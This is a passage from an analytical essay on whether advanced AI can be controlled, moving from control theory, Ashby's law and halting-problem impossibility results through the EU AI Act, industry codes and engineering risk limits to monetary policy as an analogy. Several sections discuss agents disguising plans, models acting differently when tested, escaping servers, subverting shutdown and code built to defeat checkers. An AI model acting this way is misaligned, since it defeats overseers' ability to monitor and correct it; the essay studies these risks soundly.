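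Cowan and colleagues call such systems almost uncontrollable and note that engineers treat them as uncontrollable. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) derived early bounds on the energy needed to control a whole network and showed how they depend on the time available. In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (2015), Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues then calculated how the energy needed to reach the hardest destination grows with the number of nodes, *N*. With every node driven, it grows more slowly than *N*. With only *D* driven nodes, it grows roughly as e^(*N*/*D*), or e^*N* when *D* is 1. For a network of 100 nodes, ignoring constants, this gives about 10⁴³ with one driven node, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty.

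*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) is named for this problem, that a network can be controllable in theory but take an unrealistic amount of energy to control. Driving more nodes brings the energy down to a realistic level, but engineers have to choose which nodes to drive. In their survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues describe such choices as combinatorial and usually intractable, so engineers rely on approximations.

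Control also takes less energy when fewer nodes have a required state. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports that the energy falls exponentially as the number of these nodes falls, even if the number of inputs stays the same, and that controlling every node is often infeasible and "ultimately unnecessary". These results come from linear models, and "energy" is only a loose measure of effort in a social system. Still, they suggest why a goal such as low inflation can be practical in an economy where no one could dictate every price.

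### Requisite variety

Kalman's condition needs equations describing the system, which nobody has for an AI agent at work in the world, but Ashby's law of requisite variety requires only counting disturbances and responses. Suppose a disturbance turns a pointer to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A controller sees the position and can either leave the pointer alone or turn it back by four. If it turns the pointer back from positions 4 to 7 and otherwise leaves it alone, the pointer always ends in one of four positions, 0 to 3.

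No other pair of turns does better, because any one response sends different disturbances to different positions. With two responses, at most two disturbances can end in the same position, so eight disturbances leave at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3, the responses remove at most 1, and at least 2 remain. A controller who wants the pointer at 0 every time needs eight responses.

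Ashby also concluded that a controller that responds only to error, as a thermostat does, cannot work perfectly. It gets information about disturbances only through the errors they cause, so the smaller it keeps those errors, the less information it gets. If it prevented every error, it would have no information about what to correct. Yampolskiy quotes this argument in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later version of his case that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

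People who supervise a more capable AI agent resemble the controller with two responses, because the agent may produce situations they did not foresee and have no specific remedy for. Tools can give them more responses. An automated monitor, for example, can check thousands of actions that no person has time to read, but it helps only as far as it can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Yampolskiy cites a result by Touchette and Lloyd that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce a system's disorder by at most one extra bit. If the monitor is itself a capable AI system, people have to supervise it too.

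Supervisors also need less variety in their responses when their goal is less demanding. Two responses are enough to make the pointer end between 0 and 3, although they don't control its exact position. Similarly, a company may not care which of a million possible emails an agent writes to a supplier, as long as the agent doesn't reveal trade secrets or agree to a price above a limit.

The law also assumes that different disturbances have different results under the same response, which is not true of every response. If a supervisor cuts an agent's network connection, no email leaves, whatever the agent had written. One crude response can therefore handle a very wide range of behaviour. But it also stops useful emails, and it works only if the supervisor acts in time and the agent does not prevent it. Researchers have modelled this last problem as the off-switch game.

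Yampolskiy relies on a companion theorem by Conant and Ashby, which holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control one. However, the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and a supervisor can fall far short of that and still stop the email by cutting the connection, without a model of the agent's reasoning. She does need some way to recognize when to cut it, which may become difficult if the agent can disguise its plans.

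### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers his own argument, which he presents as a proof, that none of the four types of control in his self-driving car example can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. The types range from explicit control, where the car obeys literally, to delegated control, where it acts without waiting for an order.

He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He concludes that the AI is not under control in either case. Haider repeats the argument in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and compares such orders with the unprovable statements in Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

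The paradox does refute the standard that a system must obey every order anyone can phrase. But nobody can meet that standard, because no response obeys a contradictory order. If a sergeant tells a soldier to disobey this very order, even a perfectly loyal soldier can't comply, so the failure comes from the order and doesn't show that the soldier is out of control. The failure also creates no danger. A self-driving car could report that the order makes no sense and carry on, while still stopping whenever the passenger tells it to stop.

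For delegated control, Yampolskiy considers AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He objects that people today might not share the wishes of such improved people. The AI would be serving some future humanity, which he labels H10000000, against the present one, H0. People who delegate every decision are indeed no longer in command. Yampolskiy's further claim, that we are also unsafe as long as a superintelligence's values differ from ours, is less clear. Passengers are often safe with a pilot whose values differ from theirs, if the differences do not affect the flight.

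Yampolskiy treats the two intermediate types of control, implicit and aligned, as compromises that trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, and guarantee neither. A reader of a forum summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that he examines two extremes and doesn't support the claim that nothing between them can work. Yampolskiy accepts that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He also grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable in every sense. His negative conclusion applies a standard of 100% safety to the case he considers hardest, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

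He also argues that an AI that obeys malicious users is unsafe, while one that resists their orders takes away everyone else's freedom to use it as they see fit. This argument treats "people" as a single controller. A bank vault that opens for the manager but not for a robber is under the manager's control, so the robber's failure to open it is not a loss of human control.

Linda Linsefors, a researcher, thought von Wendt and Ellen's summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. The best known of these is the halting problem.

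### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halting if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

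Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 paper that a journal published in 2021. They imagine a checker that decides whether any given program will harm humans. Take an arbitrary program *T* with an input *I*, and build a new program in two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world.
2. Perform an action that harms humans.

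The new program causes harm exactly when *T* halts, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that no procedure can contain it by blocking all of its harmful actions and no others.

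In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when he wrote. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong.

Pérez-Acle also shows that the difficulty depends on the rule. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can confirm every safe program. If the rule is "eventually answer every customer", no method can confirm every program that follows the rule or every program that breaks it. A customer who is still waiting might get an answer in the next minute, and a program that has answered everyone so far might fail the next customer.

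*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes part of Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, their appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Fox argues that containment depends on how a program works as well as on its output. For example, a program might write a secret into memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer, so that anyone watching the memory could read the secret. Rice's theorem does not cover such properties, and Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable. He accepts that the result follows if containment depends only on outputs, and he suspects that his stricter version is undecidable too.

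These limits also apply to AI checkers. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a well-behaved AI system that has to determine whether other programs enter harmful states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's and Gödel's theorems to argue that nobody can verify alignment in general.

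### Proofs about particular designs

All of these results concern methods that must work for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, even though no general method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. For example, a program that prints the date and stops will clearly never open a vault.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, which asks how much a very small program can write before it halts. The general problem is undecidable, but some cases can be solved. In 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, after the paper was published, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

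A gatekeeper can also admit only programs that come with a proof of safety and refuse the rest, so it does not have to classify every program. It will turn away some harmless programs, perhaps including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture, but a company can usually do without them. Pérez-Acle works out when such a policy is possible. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse the programs in between.

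The loss from this policy depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs seldom caused it, but a program can be designed to cause it by consulting the gatekeeper about itself and then doing the opposite. The theorems therefore matter most if an AI agent searches for code that its checker cannot judge.

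Larger checkers help only to a degree. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook *n* bits long omits some acceptable program of about *n* bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the amount of information in the cases a verifier must judge to derive a related limit that holds regardless of the verifier's computing power. A time limit makes every rule checkable in principle, since the checker can run the program until time is up. But for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for almost the full time limit.

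Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers prove programs correct in areas such as train scheduling, but thought these methods too restrictive for a superintelligence that people want to use against epidemics and poverty. Melo, Máximo and colleagues take the opposite view in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

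Melo and colleagues start from the fact that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and then stops. The question is therefore decidable in principle by checking every input, but doing so is seldom practical. A message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2³²⁰ possible versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore suggest a filter, in which a judge program examines each output and the system returns a harmless default answer if the judge rejects it. The guarantee holds however complicated the network is, because the user receives only approved outputs or the default answer.

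An agent complicates this because it runs a network repeatedly in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The title of the published version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), could mislead a hasty reader. Halting makes it possible in principle to determine whether a system is aligned, but a system that always halts can still be misaligned, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

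A proof also covers only the version of the system it was written for. Haider describes an AI that must design a more powerful successor but acts only if it can prove that the consequences are good. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so the AI cannot fully certify a successor that reasons at least as powerfully as it does. Developers can avoid this particular problem by forbidding the system to modify itself or by checking each new version separately.

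The largest omission is a program that can recognize an acceptable output. Melo and colleagues assume that such a program exists, and they admit that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Suppose a company lets an agent pay bills and installs a filter that blocks any payment above £100. Engineers can prove that no larger payment will ever go out, however intelligent the agent is, but the agent could still empty the account in payments of £99. A limit on the daily total would prevent that, and engineers could prove that this limit holds too. But neither proof would establish whether an invoice was genuine, because that depends on facts outside the program.

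## What laws and safety standards require

Few lawmakers or companies demand full control of AI, which is the demand the economy argument is meant to answer. The main legal and voluntary standards call for some steering and, more often, for correctability. The demands closest to full controllability concern superintelligence, and come from scientists and campaigners who want to prohibit it for now.

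### The European Union's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

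These are mostly demands for correctability. Monitoring and interpretation serve the same end, because an overseer who cannot recognize a fault does not know when to stop the system. The requirement that it halt in a "safe state" also addresses Yampolskiy's example of a car that stops in the middle of the highway when told to. The article does not require anyone to predict or choose every output. Even the weaker demands are qualified, since the measures must be "commensurate with the risks" and aim to "prevent or minimise" them. The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

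Overseers with these powers may still judge AI decisions badly, partly because they often cannot see how the system reached them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". Article 14 partly anticipates such errors by requiring overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a bank clerk who reviews 300 loan recommendations a day may know about the bias and still approve nearly all of them.

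Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A recruitment system already on the market by December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

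### What counts as losing control

The EU has enforced separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter on the gravest risks, lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model is steering, while modifying it and shutting it down are forms of correctability. A developer that can reliably do all three has the control that the code is meant to protect, even if it cannot explain why the model chose a particular word.

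The code also governs how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model. According to the text on the website *AI Act Documents*, each company defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed something and someone, or the model itself, may get round the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model until the risk is acceptable. It must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for release. This resembles Danzig's proposal that machines, like junior officials, should hold their powers conditionally.

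However, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The code is also voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, though a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before the developer releases a model.

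Other definitions of loss of control focus on whether control can be recovered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) use the term only where there is no clear path to regaining control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a definition by the Institute for Security and Technology that includes being unable to return the system to "a previous safe state". An operator who ends a malfunction by restarting the system has not lost control in this sense. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and the institute's warning levels run from 0 to 5. Full controllability has no degrees, because a system fails the test if there is even one state it cannot reach.

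Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) name two US measures that address loss of control: California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The California law requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It does not specify how much control a developer must have. The federal proposal, which Congress has not passed, would go further by requiring developers to submit advanced systems for government evaluation before deployment. It covers both steering and correctability, since it addresses systems that depart from their operators' instructions and systems that subvert attempts to shut them down.

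### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also publish their own standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

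This is a form of steering rather than literal obedience. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a case, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". In Yampolskiy's terms, a car whose passenger says "stop" should pull over where it is safe. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the new Spec also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

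In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have clear-cut answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A difficult case might be an agent that is halfway through moving a company's records when it is ordered to stop, and stopping at once would corrupt them.

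Article 14 concerns what people can do to a system, whereas the Spec describes a disposition that OpenAI tries to train into its models. A switch that cuts an agent's power works whatever the agent's goals are, but a trained willingness to stop may be missing when training has gone wrong. That willingness is therefore a useful addition to the switch but a poor substitute for it.

### A prohibition until AI is controllable

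The Statement on Superintelligence sets a more demanding condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only if there were strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the statement and has counted more than 134,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025.

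The Statement does not define "controllably". If the word meant full controllability, the mathematical limits in the previous section suggest that the prohibition would never end. If it meant correctability, scientists could at least work towards meeting the requirement.

The signatories quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* differ on how much safety to require. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and simply requires "adequate safety measures". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, says scientists must find out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Read literally, this is nearly as strict as Yampolskiy's standard of 100% safety, and even a word processor would fail it, since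 a kidnapper can use one to write a ransom note. Complete safety would still not require full controllability, because a system incapable of harm might do many harmless things that nobody chose.

The Statement would also require the evidence before anyone developed a superintelligence at all. Under the EU code, a company assesses risk throughout development and must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Drug regulators also put the burden of proof on the company, but they apply it before sale rather than before development. The economy argument has little force against requiring evidence first, because nobody ever had the option of testing the economy before starting it. A more serious difficulty is that the Statement requires consensus among scientists but doesn't name the level of risk they should agree on.

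### Numerical limits for engineered hazards

Regulators of older technologies often do name a level.

| Hazard | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| Each kind of catastrophic fault in an airliner | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |
| Core damage in an existing nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Core damage in a new reactor (international target) | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Death of a worker, UK limit of tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 per year |
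| Death of a member of the public, UK limit | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Risk that UK regulators consider broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |

The figure for airliners came from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed an aircraft might have a hundred kinds of catastrophic fault and divided this rate equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each kind.

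No test flight could confirm such a figure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For software, they require more rigorous development and checking where an error would have worse consequences. They do not assign software a failure rate, because it does not wear out and its errors are mistakes of design.

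The calculations depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Boeing classed a malfunction of flight-control software on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. That software was involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Nuclear targets openly allow for some failures. If the world had 400 reactors and each just met the target of one in 10,000 a year, we should expect core damage somewhere about once every 25 years. Between 1979 and 2011, five reactor cores melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors. An estimate that treated the Fukushima reactors as independent would have put the chance of several meltdowns at once far too low.

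In Britain, employers must not only meet the numerical limit but also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose factory workers face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death each year. This is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but if a cheap guard on a machine would halve the risk, the employer has to install it. Above the limit, regulators will not normally accept the risk, whatever its benefits.

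### Voluntary and imposed risks

The British limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who get paid for taking the risk. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr reported a much larger difference. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply.

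Starr inferred what risks people find acceptable from what they already put up with. Critics objected that people may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or have no alternative. Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reworked his analysis in 1975 and found the results very sensitive to the assumptions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the existing risks too high. The level of risk they would accept depended on whether it was voluntary and on other qualities, such as how familiar and how dreadful the hazard seemed.

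The same criticism applies to premise 2 of the economy argument, that people reasonably tolerate a lack of full control. Starr's factor of a thousand is too unreliable to apply to AI, but if his distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk has any force, it favours stricter standards for AI agents than for tools that endanger only their users. Someone who lets an agent manage her savings has chosen the risk, but a patient in a hospital that someone else's agent disrupts has not.

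### Estimating the risk from AI agents

Testers can estimate the rate of frequent, minor failures. If an agent completes *n* independent trial tasks without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for software that runs quickly and in many copies. The aviation figure of one in a billion would take three billion trials.

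The calculation assumes that the agent will meet the same kinds of task in use as in the test and will behave the same way. This assumption is a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may also have the same blind spot, so the company cannot multiply their failure rates as engineers do for independent control channels. The report found that no existing technique could ensure that AI is reliable enough for critical uses.

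Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way round this in 2024. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that to set the safeguards each capability requires. Its decisions would then rest mainly on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risks. For example, the company might not be able to estimate the yearly probability that an agent escapes from its servers, but it can test whether the agent can copy itself to another machine. The tiers in the EU code work in much the same way, and the code accepts risk estimates as loose as "moderate" or "critical". The drawback is that capability tests don't measure how likely an agent is to do what it can.

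Some companies instead consider marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. This is reasonable for a single release, but a series of small increases can add up to a large risk that no company decided to accept.

In a safety case, a developer sets out reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument that developers could make: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers can sometimes make the first two without estimating a probability. If an agent can spend at most £1,000 a day, its direct payments cannot exceed £365,000 in a year, whatever it does and however little anyone has tested it. The developer still has to show that the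 limit will hold and that the agent cannot do worse damage by other means, such as leaking customers' data.

### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons produced another standard, "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, and it became central to United Nations discussions the following year (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). States broadly support the ideal but have not agreed on a definition, and the standard is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticized it as subjective and vague.

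The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in 2018. They started from a theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

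A system that dispatches ambulances meets the tracking condition if it sends help to the most urgent patients first and changes its choices when a road floods or the service revises its priorities. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the head of the service understands the system's abilities and limits and accepts responsibility for using it. Nobody needs to approve each dispatch, and a dispatcher who clicks "approve" every time without understanding the system does not provide meaningful control.

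Tracking is close to steering because it allows great freedom in the details but keeps the outcome in line with people's reasons. Tracing adds responsibility, which a person can have even if they cannot stop the system in time. Liu and Xu also require effective intervention, and would vary that requirement with the stakes. For example, an AI system could enter data on its own, while a surgical robot would leave the final decision to a person.

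### Control over another agent

All of these standards assume that control over AI is good, at least up to a point. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. As Chin and colleagues summarize his argument, control has several dimensions and its value depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Nyholm was especially concerned about humanoid robots, arguing that the more a robot resembles a person, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, if only because of what that wish represents.

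Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want limited but considerable control over AI. People already have this kind of control over one another, and it isn't obviously wrong. For example, an employer may direct an employee's work and dismiss her, but may not run the rest of her life.

Nyholm's objection therefore applies more strongly to full controllability than to the oversight that Article 14 requires. A hospital that can suspend a surgeon does not treat her as a slave. This comparison would be weaker if AI systems had interests of their own, because a surgeon survives suspension but an AI system does not survive being shut down and deleted.

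## Evidence from economic policy

Governments steer economies without fully controlling them, and their best-documented tool is interest rates. Central banks raise or lower rates to keep inflation near a target, which is 2% a year in Britain, the euro area and the United States. Decades of research show how much control this gives them over the economy.

### From an interest rate to prices

The Bank of England sets Bank Rate, the interest it pays on money that commercial banks deposit with it overnight. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) explains that when Bank Rate rises, market interest rates rise too, because a bank that can earn 5% at the Bank of England has no reason to lend to anyone else for less. Rates on mortgages and business loans also rise, but only partly. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (Fernández Salguero,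 2025) reports that about 80% of a change in the central bank's rate reaches lending rates in the long run.

People then spend less. British households cut their spending by about £50 for every extra £100 they owe on their mortgage, while savers tend to keep most of what they gain. Firms invest less, and the pound usually rises, which makes imports cheaper. With fewer customers and more people looking for work, firms raise prices and wages more slowly.

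Monetary policy takes time to affect inflation because firms do not reconsider their prices every day. Before the pandemic, only about 20% of British prices changed in a given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. Expectations can shorten the delay. A firm that believes inflation will be low next year has less reason to raise its prices now, so a central bank's power over inflation depends partly on whether people believe the bank will use it.

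### Estimating the effect

Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together even if the rates don't cause the inflation. To isolate the effect of rates, economists look for changes that nobody expected. One method measures how market interest rates move in the half hour around a central bank's announcement, when other news is unlikely to move them. Economists then follow prices and output over the next months and years.

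Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 studies and found that prices took an average of 29 months to reach their lowest point after a rise in interest rates. In developed economies the delay was between 25 and 50 months. The European Central Bank's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy* describes the delays as "long, variable and uncertain".

The size of the effect is also in doubt, because published studies are not a representative sample. A researcher who finds that higher rates raised prices may assume the result is a mistake and not publish it. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues (2025) pooled 409 studies in *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices* and found strong signs of such selection. They estimated that a statistically significant fall in output two years after a rate rise was about 35 times as likely to appear in the literature as a significant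 increase. Correcting for this selection reduced the estimated effects by half or more. *Monetary policy transmission*, a report edited by Bobasu, Ciccarelli and Notarpietro, gives somewhat larger corrected estimates for the euro area.

| Effect of raising rates by one percentage point | Fall in prices | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| UK studies (Burr and Willems) | 0.3–1.0% | 0.5–1.4% |
| 409 studies, as published (Enzinger and colleagues) | 0.75% | 1.0% |
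| 409 studies, corrected (Enzinger and colleagues) | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Euro area, corrected (Bobasu and colleagues, scaled up from a quarter-point rise) | 0.32% | 0.56% |

The highest figure for prices is more than six times the lowest. The ranges around the corrected estimates often include zero, as Fernández Salguero notes, so the statistics alone do not always establish even the direction of the effect. Enzinger and colleagues calculate that the correction also raises the ratio of lost output to lower prices from 1.3 to 1.7, so lowering inflation appears to involve a greater loss of output.

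### Choosing a dose under uncertainty

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a policymaker should use a tool of uncertain strength. Suppose inflation is *g* points above target and each unit of the tool lowers it by *b* points, where *b* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of *s*. After *u* units, the remaining gap is *g* − *bu*. If the policymaker wants the square of this gap to be as small as possible on average, the quantity to minimize is

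(*g* − *u*)² + *s*²*u*²

The minimum is at *u* = *g*/(1 + *s*²). With no uncertainty, the best dose is *g*, which closes the gap completely. If *s* is 0.5, the best dose is 0.8*g*.

If the gap is 5 points, a full dose of 5 closes it on average, but uncertainty about the tool's strength adds 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 to the average squared miss. A dose of 4 leaves an expected gap of 1 point, but uncertainty adds only 0.25 × 16 = 4, for a total of 5. A larger dose magnifies any error about the tool's strength, so the best dose aims to close only four-fifths of the gap. Other uncertainty, such as about next year's oil price, does not change the best dose, because the dose does not magnify it.

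Brainard's result assumes that the problem stays the same size while the policymaker holds back, and that doing too much is as bad as doing too little. The first assumption may fail if people come to expect high inflation and set prices accordingly, because a weak response may then let inflation rise. Later economists also showed that uncertainty about how long inflation will persist can justify a stronger response. Anyone citing Brainard in favour of light regulation of AI would have to defend both assumptions. His reasoning could equally support a small first deployment of an AI agent whose effects are uncertain.

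### The disinflation after 1979

The United States tried something close to gradual doses in the 1970s, with poor results. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, alternated between fighting inflation and fighting unemployment, and inflation kept returning (Federal Reserve History, *Recession of 1981–82*). On 6 October 1979 its new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that the Fed would restrict the supply of bank reserves and let interest rates move freely (Medley, *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures*).

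The Fed's first attempt to bring down inflation failed. Monthly figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Even the Volcker Fed slashed interest rates during recessions* show the Fed's main interest rate at 17.6% in April 1980. Unemployment rose, the Fed relented, and by July the rate had fallen to 9%. By the following January it had risen to 19%. Interest rates on ten-year government bonds kept rising for most of 1981, possibly because investors expected the Fed to relent again.

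The Federal Reserve did not give in this time, although car dealers sent it coffins filled with the keys of unsold cars and a congressman threatened to impeach its chairman, Paul Volcker. Inflation fell from 11.6% in March 1980 to 3.7% in 1983. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, and among car manufacturing workers it was 24% at the end of that year.

Economists had overestimated the cost of lowering inflation. Arthur Okun had estimated that each one-point reduction would cost about 10% of a year's output, which implies 60% for a six-point reduction. The actual loss was about 20% by conventional calculations. The Fed therefore brought inflation down without being able to predict the cost to within a factor of three. It also could not spare particular industries, because one interest rate affects everyone who borrows.

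### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Forty years later, central banks had far better data and models, but they did not foresee the next surge in inflation. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected UK inflation to peak at 4%. It reached 11.1% in October 2022. In December 2021 Fed officials forecast that US inflation would be 2.6% in 2022, but it was nearly 6%. They also expected their interest rate to be below 1% at the end of 2022, and it was above 4%.

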